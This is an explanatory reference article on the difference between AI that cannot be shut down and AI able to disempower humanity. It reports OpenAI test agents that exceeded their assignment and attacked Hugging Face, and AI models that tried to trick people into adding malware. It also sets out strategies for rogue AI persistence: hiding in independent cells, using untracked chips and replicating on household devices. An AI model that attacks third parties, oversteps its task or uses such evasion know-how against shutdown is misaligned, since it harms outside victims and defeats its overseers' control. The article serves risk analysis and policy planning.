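# Uncontainable AI and AI capable of disempowering humanity

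## What separates an AI that cannot be shut down from one that can disempower humanity?

Uncontainable AI is AI that keeps running despite people's attempts to shut it down. Disempowering capability is the ability to permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. An AI can have either property without the other. It could be very hard to remove but far too weak to overthrow anyone. It could also be capable of overthrowing everyone while still running in a building with a working off switch. Writers on AI risk often treat the two as a single danger because they assume that an AI nobody can stop will defeat humanity.

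Both worries begin with misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems on tasks instead of writing out their aims line by line, and a system can learn to do well on the tasks in ways that nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 AI agents, which are AI systems that take long series of actions with little human help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents stated that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway, and a few refused. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*,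 OpenAI later described the incident as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

Much of the press called these agents rogue. In the stricter sense used here, a rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts without any human or organisation able to direct it, whether or not it is malicious. The July agents don't meet this definition, because they ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a technology law scholar similarly objects that headlines about rogue agents leave readers thinking the companies could have done little. The scholar argues that software with a fixed objective and no specified limits will predictably try every option. This objection is fair for the July agents, but it would be much weaker if a system capable of self-replication had spread to machines its developer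 did not own. Self-replication means that a system installs and starts a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The rogue population is all the running copies of rogue AI, and it can be measured by number of copies or by computing power.

Some AI models are already beyond their developers' reach because the developers published their weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone can run one of these open-weight models, and nobody can recall it. This does not make the model rogue, since whoever runs a copy normally directs it. But somebody could start a copy, give it money and instructions to keep itself running, and then give up their own means of controlling it.

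A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows people that AI could cause one. OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom considers the attack the clearest warning shot so far. The warning window is the time between the first clear sign of dangerous misalignment and the point after which no response can prevent catastrophe. Estimates of its length depend a good deal on whether one expects the window to close when an AI can no longer be shut down or when it can disempower humanity.

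### Surviving human effort and defeating it

An AI is uncontainable if it would survive people's attempts to remove it, whereas it has disempowering capability if it could remove people from power if it tried. An AI can be uncontainable because it hides or because it is too much trouble to remove, but hiding is not enough to disempower humanity, since it does not let the AI govern anything.

The second definition is deliberately demanding. An AI that wrecked one country's banks would not meet it, nor would one that killed a great many people, if the survivors could rebuild and choose their own course. An AI that caused human extinction would meet it, and so would one that left everyone living comfortably but ensured that no human decision ever again made a difference. Both definitions concern ability, so an AI might have either capability without being inclined to use it.

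Uncontainability has an extra complication, which is that nobody can sensibly claim it without saying what people have tried. Any program stops if someone destroys every computer that could run it. An AI that one administrator cannot get rid of in an afternoon might not last a week against a serious police operation. The claim therefore needs a level of effort attached, and the levels get expensive quickly:

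1. The operator ends a process. This takes one person a few seconds, and it fails if a second copy is running somewhere the operator has not looked.
2. The company shuts down its servers. Every copy on the company's own hardware stops, and so does the service to its customers. Copies elsewhere carry on.
3. Police and cloud providers act together. They close accounts, freeze payments and seize machines, which deals with copies on rented computers. Machines whose owners have no idea that they are hosting anything are harder to deal with.
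4. States coordinate. Governments pursue copies across borders, including into countries that would otherwise look away, and order network operators and device makers to help.
5. The world accepts severe damage to its own networks. Governments cut connections, power down data centres and wipe devices wholesale, at a cost in payments, medicine, food distribution and probably lives.

The July agents sit at the bottom of this ladder. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure and kept going until 19 July, when, according to ITWeb, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting the runs down. OpenAI had not detected the activity for nearly all of those six days and so was not trying to stop it, which means the agents' persistence does not show that they could survive an attempt to shut them down.

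ITWeb contrasts the July agents with a "self-sovereign" agent, a term from a March 2026 paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley. Such an agent would earn revenue, hold it in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buy its own computing power and replicate in order to persist. ITWeb claims that people can already buy everything needed to build one, so no new research is required. If that is right, the agent would survive levels one and two, because no single operator or company controls all of it. It might not survive level three, because the companies that rent it computers can cut off its access.

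Whether a rogue AI can be contained depends on the aim of the containment effort as well as its level. The aim can be eradication, which means removing every copy, or suppression, which means keeping the number of copies small. Police and cloud providers might fail completely at eradication and still hold the AI to a few hundred poorly functioning copies for decades, so the word "uncontainable" is ambiguous unless the aim is specified.

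People would not necessarily use every means they have to shut down an AI. A rogue population that does little harm may persist because dismantling the internet would do more damage than tolerating it. Governments would presumably find level five easier to order if they trusted that supplies of electricity, food and medicine would continue afterwards, so how far they would go depends partly on preparations that have nothing to do with AI.

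Near the highest levels, the two capabilities begin to overlap. An AI that survived level five would need hardware and electricity that humans either could not reach or did not dare to touch. It would also have to defend them or be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep their own hardware, power and supply chains running without human labour. An AI that met these requirements would be a long way towards taking over. At lower levels the overlap mostly disappears, because a copy on a forgotten machine can survive without defences or self-sufficiency.

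### Four combinations

If one fixes the effort at level three, police and cloud providers acting together, the two capabilities combine in four ways.

| | Cannot disempower humanity | Can disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Level three would shut it down** | An ordinary chatbot | A system in a company's data centre that staff could switch off but do not, or not in time |
| **Survives level three** | A rogue population on poorly secured consumer devices | An escaped superintelligence |

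When most people hear "uncontainable AI" or "AI capable of disempowering humanity", they picture an escaped superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task and loose on the world's networks. This may be why people confuse the two terms.

A rogue AI population on consumer devices would be hard to eradicate, like the rats of New York. Copies could spread across home computers and badly maintained office machines without the owners noticing, and there would be no cloud account to close. The table leaves open whether such machines could run an AI worth worrying about. Ordinary malware gives some idea of what living with this might be like. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes cybercriminals, viruses and worms as a fact of life that costs trillions of dollars a year but is largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching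 the holes. A capable AI might be harder to manage because, unlike a worm, it might study the patches and find ways around them.

An obvious objection to the example of the system in the data centre is that an AI strong enough to defeat all of humanity could surely defeat the three people on the night shift. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar premise from Vold and Harris, that humans may be unable to control an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage over them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

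The objection confuses having an ability with having used it. A chess engine that could beat any grandmaster can still be unplugged on the first move. Similarly, an AI able to disempower humanity can still be shut down until it acts. The danger is that nobody has much reason to shut it down while it is earning money, it has given no clear sign of trouble, and a rival company is running one just like it. By the time the staff have a reason, the system may have made the off switch ineffective. The objection does show that this combination, an AI that could disempower humanity but can still be shut down, is probably unstable and may not last long. It doesn't show that the combination is impossible, and while it lasts, humanity's safety depends on someone being willing to press the switch.

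The placements in the table depend on the level of effort assumed. At level five, consumer devices might move up a row, because governments willing to wipe devices en masse could perhaps clear them. At level one, much ordinary software would move down.

### What the existing terms track

Researchers and lawyers already use several sets of terms for these cases, most of them built around the phrase "loss of control". They classify cases by who has lost control, by what the AI has gained access to or escaped from, or by how much harm results. None of these classifications matches either capability exactly.

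Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, draws the simplest distinction, which is based on who has lost control. In a loss of local control, the people legally responsible for an AI can no longer control it. In a loss of general control, no human can. Uuk and colleagues reproduce the passage in their 2024 taxonomy. A thief who steals a model and uses it causes only a loss of local control, because the thief controls it. General loss of control is very close to rogue AI but further from uncontainable AI, because it includes no attempt at shutdown. For example, no human can control a drone whose radio has failed, but it will come down when its battery runs out. Scherer adds that control, once lost, may be hard to regain if designers have built the AI to learn and adapt. This is a step towards uncontainability, though he does not specify how much effort regaining control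 would take. His distinction does not address disempowerment.

The taxonomy around the quotation blurs the distinction further. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks in 86 academic papers into 13 categories, one of which, "Control", covers misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI. A permanent loss of human power would fit there, or under "Irreversible change" or "Power". The researchers were recording how academics write and took no position on which risks are plausible, so the confusion comes from the literature they reviewed.

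Sourbut, writing in October 2026 with the Hugging Face attack as his running example, separates four types of rogue activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He says the first two have happened and the other two are still hypothetical but perhaps near. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a case of trickery, in which models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to fool people into adding malware to an open-source software project. An AI's ability to break in or break out doesn't show how long it would last against a determined response. OpenAI started turning off the July agents after they had done both.

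Full escape, taken literally, is the type nearest to uncontainable AI, though again someone would have to specify what the escaped system can survive. In insider infiltration, an AI works inside an organisation that trusts it, so it doesn't need to go anywhere. It could be the system in the data centre, which is able to disempower humanity but has a working off switch, or it could be capable only of petty embezzlement. Sourbut's four types describe what an AI has got into or out of, not how much it could do from there.

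Lawmakers and expert bodies have mostly defined loss of control by its result. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus. Some of the definitions come close to uncontainability. A group of researchers who met in Singapore described AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", but didn't specify how much effort must have gone into finding one. An advisory report by the firm Gladstone described a system that "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", which is the most extreme degree of uncontainability. A statement from a 2025 expert meeting in Shanghai included catastrophic and existential risk in its definition, which combines uncontainability with the ability to disempower humanity. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley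 and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, and counts any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which includes many ordinary bugs.

A United Nations scientific panel added another definition of loss of control in September 2026. As Hindustan Times reports it, the term means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Because of the "or", the definition covers both a system that people cannot direct but can easily stop and one that they can do nothing about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase in this wide sense in November, when he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave OpenAI's July agents as his example. He is right in that sense, but a listener could easily take him to mean something much worse.

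Apollo proposes grading loss-of-control events by degree. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt. They derived three degrees from the plot. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control is maximally severe and permanent, and they give human extinction as an example. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the degrees are inexact.

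Apollo's plot does not map directly onto the two-by-two table, although persistence looks like uncontainability and severity looks something like disempowerment. Apollo's persistence axis describes how long the harm lasts, not how long the AI does. If an AI released a pathogen and its operator deleted it the next morning, the harm would persist without the AI. If a rogue population sat quietly on old laptops for twenty years, the AI would persist without doing much harm. That population doesn't fit naturally into any of the three degrees either, since it is too hard to contain for a Deviation and does too little damage for Bounded Loss of Control. Part of the reason may be that the researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, which makes it difficult for anything with little economic impact to count as persistent.

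The table's right-hand column has similar problems. The degrees apply to events, so they don't cover a system that could take over but has not yet acted. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment from their scope because of its uncertain nature, so the scale has no grade for a future in which people survive without any power. These may be sensible choices for the sort of reader they had in mind, such as an official who has to decide whether an incident was a national emergency. But they mean that nobody can use the scale to tell whether a system has either capability.

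### Why the order of arrival matters

People who agree on when the warning window opened can still disagree by years about when it closes. Suppose that a rogue AI population that coordinated states cannot eradicate appears first, and AI capable of disempowering humanity comes later. If the window closes when the rogue population appears, every safeguard that matters has to be in place before then. If it closes only when AI can disempower humanity, people could also use the time in between to secure their devices, restrict access to powerful computers and argue about what to do next, while living with an AI population they could not get rid of. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk takes roughly the second view, that rogue AIs may be hard to remove yet unable to take over.

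The window closes when no response can prevent catastrophe. That could happen before any AI is capable of causing one, if the AI population is sure to grow strong enough and nothing humans do will stop it. The case for the earlier closing date is therefore stronger than it may look, because it does not require rogue AIs to be capable of takeover when they become impossible to remove. The dispute is about whether an AI population that humans can suppress but not eradicate stays weak. The closing date also depends on how much effort humans put into removal, because an AI that survives its own developer's shutdown will probably arrive earlier than one that survives a coalition of states. Anyone who says that the window closes when AI becomes uncontainable has to specify that level of effort to identify a date.

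An AI could also become capable of disempowering humanity before it becomes impossible to shut down. A company might train such a system and keep it in its own data centre, believing it to be safely contained. The window for action could then close while every off switch still worked and no rogue copy was running anywhere. A government that had planned to act once an AI could not be shut down would not yet have acted.

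## What would make a rogue AI impossible to shut down?

AI companies are already building kill switches for their systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch only works on machines the company controls.

To keep running, a copy of a rogue AI running elsewhere would need its own parameters, computers to run them on, a way to get more computers, and the ability to copy itself at least as fast as people find the copies.

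An agent that works by sending requests to a model on a company's servers depends on that company, which can cut off its access. An agent with a complete copy of the model's parameters has the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the company. It might have stolen the copy from its developer, or it might be running on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

An AI's parameters can be stored on a disk for years, but they do nothing until a computer runs them. Small models run on a good home computer. The largest need several specialised servers working together, so a more capable AI has fewer places where it could run undetected, until someone finds a way to make it smaller.

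A rogue AI could keep itself running by earning enough to rent computers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, gives a simple example in a 2024 post, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. If a suitable chip rents for a dollar an hour, an AI that can earn a dollar an hour without interruption can pay for itself, and any extra income can pay for copies. Segerie expects roughly exponential growth at first and then probably a plateau, which would leave the AI "like an endemic virus that is hard to shut down".

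According to one reply to the post, a rogue AI may not earn enough from its work to pay for copies of itself, because companies will legally run enormous numbers of similar agents and competition among them will push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing it uses. I find no flaw in this argument for honest work. It is weaker for fraud, where the income does not come from a competitive market, and for stolen computing power, which costs the thief nothing, although the victims of these crimes complain.

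### Why some copies might survive

Hjalmar Wijk, then a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took up the question in the discussion of autonomous replication that followed. Somebody had suggested that rogue AIs would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Another participant replied that the more labour the AIs had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. The same participant thought the authorities would struggle to stop AIs from making money through crime but could fairly easily stop them from spending it on computing power.

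Wijk said that people could certainly limit the scale of rogue AI operations but might find it quite hard to shut down all of them. He gave three reasons.

Chips suitable for running a rogue AI are widespread, from gaming computers to data centres, and nobody tracks most of them. Another participant said he had rented three high-end servers the week before without any identity check. Wijk thought that keeping rogue AIs from getting any chips would take an absurd amount of effort in a world like that of 2024. Even if the United States and its allies began confiscating chips, another country might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers tired of the strict ones.

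His second reason is that the AIs could divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each of which worked out its own security. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding any given cell within a year. If there are 100 cells and they fail independently, the investigators' chance of finding every cell is about 1 in 38,000, but it rises to 90% if all the cells share one mistake that exposes them together.

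Much therefore depends on whether the cells are independent. They may not be, because copies of one model will tend to have similar ideas, including about where to hide. Investigators who obtained the model could run it to see what ideas it came up with. Wijk's cells would have to vary their security deliberately. He thinks they would have enough labour to do this, but it is harder for a hundred identical minds than for a hundred gangs of different people.

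Wijk's third reason is that insurgencies and hacker networks have historically been very hard to eliminate fully, even for pursuers with great resources. Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and fugitive groups are imperfect precedents, because human operators and sympathisers helped them recover, and a rogue AI might have neither.

Wijk explicitly limits his claim. He thinks the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply of AI chips, and that their position would get worse over time as people handled newer and better chips more carefully. He does not claim that they could obtain 5% or more of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate organisation. He also does not claim that the skills needed to survive would by themselves create a risk of takeover, or even of significant damage. He says the AIs would probably need considerably greater abilities,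 many more resources, or an existing role in an institution such as the military to pose that risk. He does not think the main danger to focus on is fairly dumb agents copying themselves until they cause a massive disaster.

The remaining claim is that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk concluded that if tests showed a model could not manage the cybersecurity needed to stay hidden, this would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat as an independent rogue agent. Another participant pointed out that such a model might still do serious harm with the access its developer had given it, and Wijk agreed that the tests would not rule that out.

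### A population with a ceiling

The participant who said that labour gives rogue AIs away and Wijk, who said that some would survive anyway, can both be right, as a small population model illustrates. The model is this reference's own, not Wijk's, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Let N be the number of running copies, and measure time in days. The population changes at the rate

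dN/dt = bN − (d + kN)N

Here b, the copying rate, is the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per day. The base removal rate, d, is the fraction of copies that people would find and shut down each day even if there were very few copies and little concern about them. Each additional copy raises the removal rate for all the others by k, because a larger population steals more, annoys more people, leaves more evidence and leads governments to hire more investigators.

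When there are few copies, kN is close to zero and the population grows at a rate of b − d. As it grows, the removal rate climbs, until at some size people are removing copies exactly as fast as the copies are multiplying. This happens when d + kN = b, so the stable size is

N = (b − d)/k

If b = 0.10, d = 0.04 and k = 0.000006, the stable size is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.000006, or 10,000 copies. The population shrinks when it is above 10,000, because removals outpace copying, and grows back when it is below. The table gives the stable size for these rates and some variations.

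| Rates | Stable size | Copies removed per day at that size |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.10, d = 0.04, k = 0.000006 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| k ten times larger | 1,000 | 100 |
| d doubled to 0.08 | about 3,300 | about 330 |
| b halved to 0.05 | about 1,700 | about 80 |
| d raised to 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

If a government made its response to a growing population ten times as strong, k would increase tenfold, and the population would fall from 10,000 to 1,000 and stay there. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 100. However large k becomes, the stable size never reaches zero, because the response weakens as the population shrinks. Raising k can therefore suppress the population but not eradicate it. Eradication requires raising d above b, or lowering b below d, so that copies disappear faster than they multiply even when very few are left to notice.

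The population is "persistent" because b is greater than d, and "limited" because k is greater than zero. The participant who said that labour gives rogue AIs away was making a point about k. Wijk agreed that k is greater than zero, so he expected people to be able to limit the AIs' scale. He cited untracked chips and separate cells to argue that b would probably remain greater than d.

The number of takedowns is a poor measure of how well suppression is working. If the population were stable at 10,000 copies, people would be shutting down 1,000 copies a day, and the average copy would last ten days. The authorities could report many takedowns even though the population wasn't shrinking. If they then made k ten times larger, daily takedowns would fall to 100, and someone who saw only that figure might think they had stopped trying.

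One large raid would not be enough either. If police removed 99% of the 10,000 copies in a day and then returned to their usual routine, the remaining 100 would grow back to 5,000 in about eleven weeks.

Eradication would also require patience. If people raised d to 0.12 and kept it there, the number of copies in the model would take about thirteen months to fall from 10,000 to below one. For much of that time, only a few hundred copies would remain and they would do very little visible harm, but hunting them would cost as much as before, so governments would probably question the spending.

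The model leaves out luck, which matters when there are very few copies. If k were a thousand times larger than in the first row, the stable size would be ten copies, and chance alone would wipe out a population that small in a little over two years on average. This kind of luck would make no practical difference at a thousand copies, but shared mistakes, which the model also leaves out, could kill most of a large population at once.

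The model also leaves out two things that favour the AI, because it counts only running copies. Segerie's post argues that an AI could lie dormant on local computers, and that anyone could download an open-weight model and start it again. The AI could then spread from a single place where it had persisted. Eradication therefore means reducing N to zero and then making sure that no person or machine starts another copy. I think this is the strongest reason to expect suppression, rather than eradication, to be the realistic aim for an open-weight model, though it is weaker for a stolen model whose parameters only the AI holds. The post also acknowledges that early versions may be very dumb and that society could stop them if they became too disruptive.

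Second, the model treats b, d and k as fixed. An AI that learned to hide better would lower d and k, and one that grew more capable might not stay limited at all. Governments could also lower b by recording where high-end chips are and requiring sellers and cloud companies to check who their customers are. In the model, this routine administrative work would count for as much as daily police raids.

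### If governments were willing to break things

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, considered whether measures at the highest level of effort would work. He assumed a much more dangerous rogue AI than Wijk did, one that has spread around the world or is about to, may be able to function without human maintainers, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looked at three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI.

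The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded in space. At full strength it could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small electronic components. However, Vermeer estimates that each explosion would deliver more than three quarters of full strength to only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover between pulses.

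Buildings also weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be among the better shielded buildings. Vermeer says that nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse. The attack might be more effective against power lines, but people need those at least as much as the AI does, and might need them to keep fighting it. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks the authorities would probably do better to cut the electricity if they know which data centres are running the AI.

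Shutting down the internet sounds milder, but it turns out to be hard to do. Vermeer examines three ways:

- **Routing.** The large networks at the core of the internet could all stop announcing the routes through which others reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of most of these companies at the same moment, and many of them are foreign.
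- **Names.** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer thinks that this may be the more tractable target. But other computers keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would take about a day to fail, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
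- **Cables.** Over a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables carry the traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it, though slower routes would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time.

Even if one of these methods worked, it would, in his words, "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

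The population model gives a rough estimate of how long the shutdown would have to last. If it reduced b to zero and investigators kept removing copies at their usual rate, 10,000 copies would take nearly seven months to fall below one. Segerie argues that the world's logistics depend on the internet and that stopping it would eventually starve the cities. Food shortages could affect the investigators too, so they might not keep up their usual rate.

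Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as it could and take up processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. This would lower b in the model. The other version, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and remove it, which would raise d.

He finds these tools more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative. A hunter would need freedom to act against an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and these requirements may be incompatible. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find scattered machines. I think this point deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of escaped AI, because humans would start with nearly all the computers.

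Vermeer also suggests combining the options, with AI tools first, a shutdown to limit further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. He thinks even this might not be enough. He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising.

Vermeer's findings are discouraging, but they do not show that states could never eradicate a limited rogue population. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres and separating networks, and anything that would require lengthy coordination with other countries from scratch. Many of the obstacles he found, such as foreign companies that the US government does not control, exist because he assumed that one country was acting alone and in a hurry. He says other options could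 become available if partners had planned together in advance. His paper examines the most violent measures fairly thoroughly but hardly considers a slower effort in which many governments close accounts, inspect data centres and seize machines. A limited population would be much more likely to face the slower effort, because no government would use a nuclear weapon against 10,000 rogue copies.

Nobody seems to have a plan for shutting down a rogue AI that waits before it acts, either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They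 wanted an advance plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one.

The exercise is weak evidence about whether eradication is possible, because the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents had spread, but it is better evidence about preparation. The participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and they first had to advise the president before anyone knew that an AI was responsible. In the model, d covers only copies that people recognise, so it would presumably be low while everyone was looking for Chinese hackers.

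### Systems that nobody dares to switch off

An AI could also be hard to shut down even if people knew where all its copies were. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a legal article about states' duty to regulate AI, argues that if an AI is integrated into power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, people may be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilisation.

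California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down completely, and to consider that doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act provides for a "stop" button or something similar that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. Halting in a safe state would be difficult for a system that balances the electricity supply. Druzin and colleagues consider it debatable whether such measures would work in practice.

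An embedded AI would not need to be superintelligent, or even especially clever, to benefit from people's reluctance to shut it down. If a mediocre system that ran a large country's payments stopped following instructions, the central bank might still hesitate to turn it off. That system would be rogue, and it might be uncontainable with any effort its owners were willing to make, even if it never copied itself, hid or earned money.

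The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how much disruption switching off any particular system would cause, and that must depend on how quickly people have to do it. Immediately turning off the AI that runs a power grid might cause blackouts. Replacing it over two years, one region at a time, might require little more than overtime work, provided that the AI did not interfere. If it did interfere, it would have some leverage, because it could threaten to cause the blackouts its owners were trying to avoid.

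How disruptive a shutdown would be also depends on what people keep in reserve. A grid operator with staff who can run the system by hand can switch the AI off with much less disruption than one that laid them all off to save money. Many participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, so that the country could get through an attack by rogue AI. The same backups would make it easier to switch off an AI that was already running the infrastructure.

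## How close are current AI systems to surviving outside human control?

Several research groups have shown AI models installing working copies of a model on other computers, usually on networks the researchers had made easy to enter. None of these experiments shows an AI keeping itself running for months while people try to remove it.

The experiments that drew the most attention came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on 12 October 2026. Anthropic tested whether an AI could spread without using a data centre, by running on cheap, badly secured household electronics.

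### Models on television boxes

Anthropic's researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a large model, so they split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across all 15. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That is roughly 18 English words a minute, at about three quarters of a word per token.

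In a separate experiment, the researchers built a network of eight simulated Android devices, each of which let in anyone who connected to it, and set an AI agent to spread across them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It stayed on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a ninetieth of its size, on each device it reached. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself because it takes up more than a terabyte and could not have run on the simulated devices.

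Models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. None of the other open-weight models managed it unless GLM-5.2 directed the work, even though they could ask a larger model for help. The smaller models could handle individual steps. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. But every model that could complete the whole sequence by itself was too big to run on the devices.

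Anthropic projects that small models, in the 30-billion-parameter class, could close this gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* quotes the company as saying that "small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after". These replicators are malware that spreads a model's parameters together with the software to run them.

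The projection uses a model's general ability to estimate whether it can replicate. This is a reasonable rough guide, but GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to finish the test, so nobody knows how much weaker a model could be and still succeed. A small model might also reach the same overall score but lose track of a long task. Chris Canal, head of the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, and added that Anthropic's staff very likely have information he lacks.

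Even if the projection is right, the TV boxes would be very slow. Anthropic estimates that Gemma4-26B-A4B, at the speed it reached on the boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model working on a new host. This would limit b, the copying rate in the population model, to about one new copy every three to six days. Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to do the same. An ordinary worm can start running within seconds of reaching a machine it was built for.

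If an AI agent and each of its copies made another copy every 28 hours, and nobody removed any, there would be two million copies in about 25 days. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours a device. That figure makes the threat look more remote than it is, because the copies would share the work.

The better reason for calm is that all those devices would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of Android devices, had more than two million machines at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a combined output of roughly 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. H100s usually come eight to a server, so this is equivalent to about five servers. The real figure might be lower, because the 15 boxes shared a local network and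 boxes in different homes would have slower connections. It might be higher, because a real replicator could look for better hardware than TV boxes.

### How much was new

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor, has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote an analysis of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that knocked Amazon, PayPal and other large sites offline for many users in 2016. He told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but pointed out that the break-in in Anthropic's experiment was trivial and the network was emulated.

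Bailey also thinks "self-replicating" is somewhat inaccurate, because a worm puts a full copy of itself on each new machine and Anthropic's agent did not. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on most machines and send it instructions from elsewhere. He doesn't consider the ability to work on many kinds of device new either. Mirai already did that, although people had to adapt its code for each new chip design. AI might take over that work and make attacks cheaper, but Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

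Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, made a similar complaint in a post reproduced in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). He called the work interesting engineering but not yet evidence of AI worms spreading by themselves in the real world.

Bailey and Shwartz Ziv are right about what the experiments demonstrated. But the complaint about trivial access matters less for household devices than for a bank, because Kimwolf could hardly have reached two million machines if their owners had protected them well. A rogue AI would find it harder to run a capable model on such devices than to break into them.

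In a November manuscript, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked AI models to write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce the same program, so that the cycle can continue. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models run on local machines did. At least two models close to the size in Anthropic's projection can therefore already write a working replicator, but the tiny language model that replicates can do nothing else. Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

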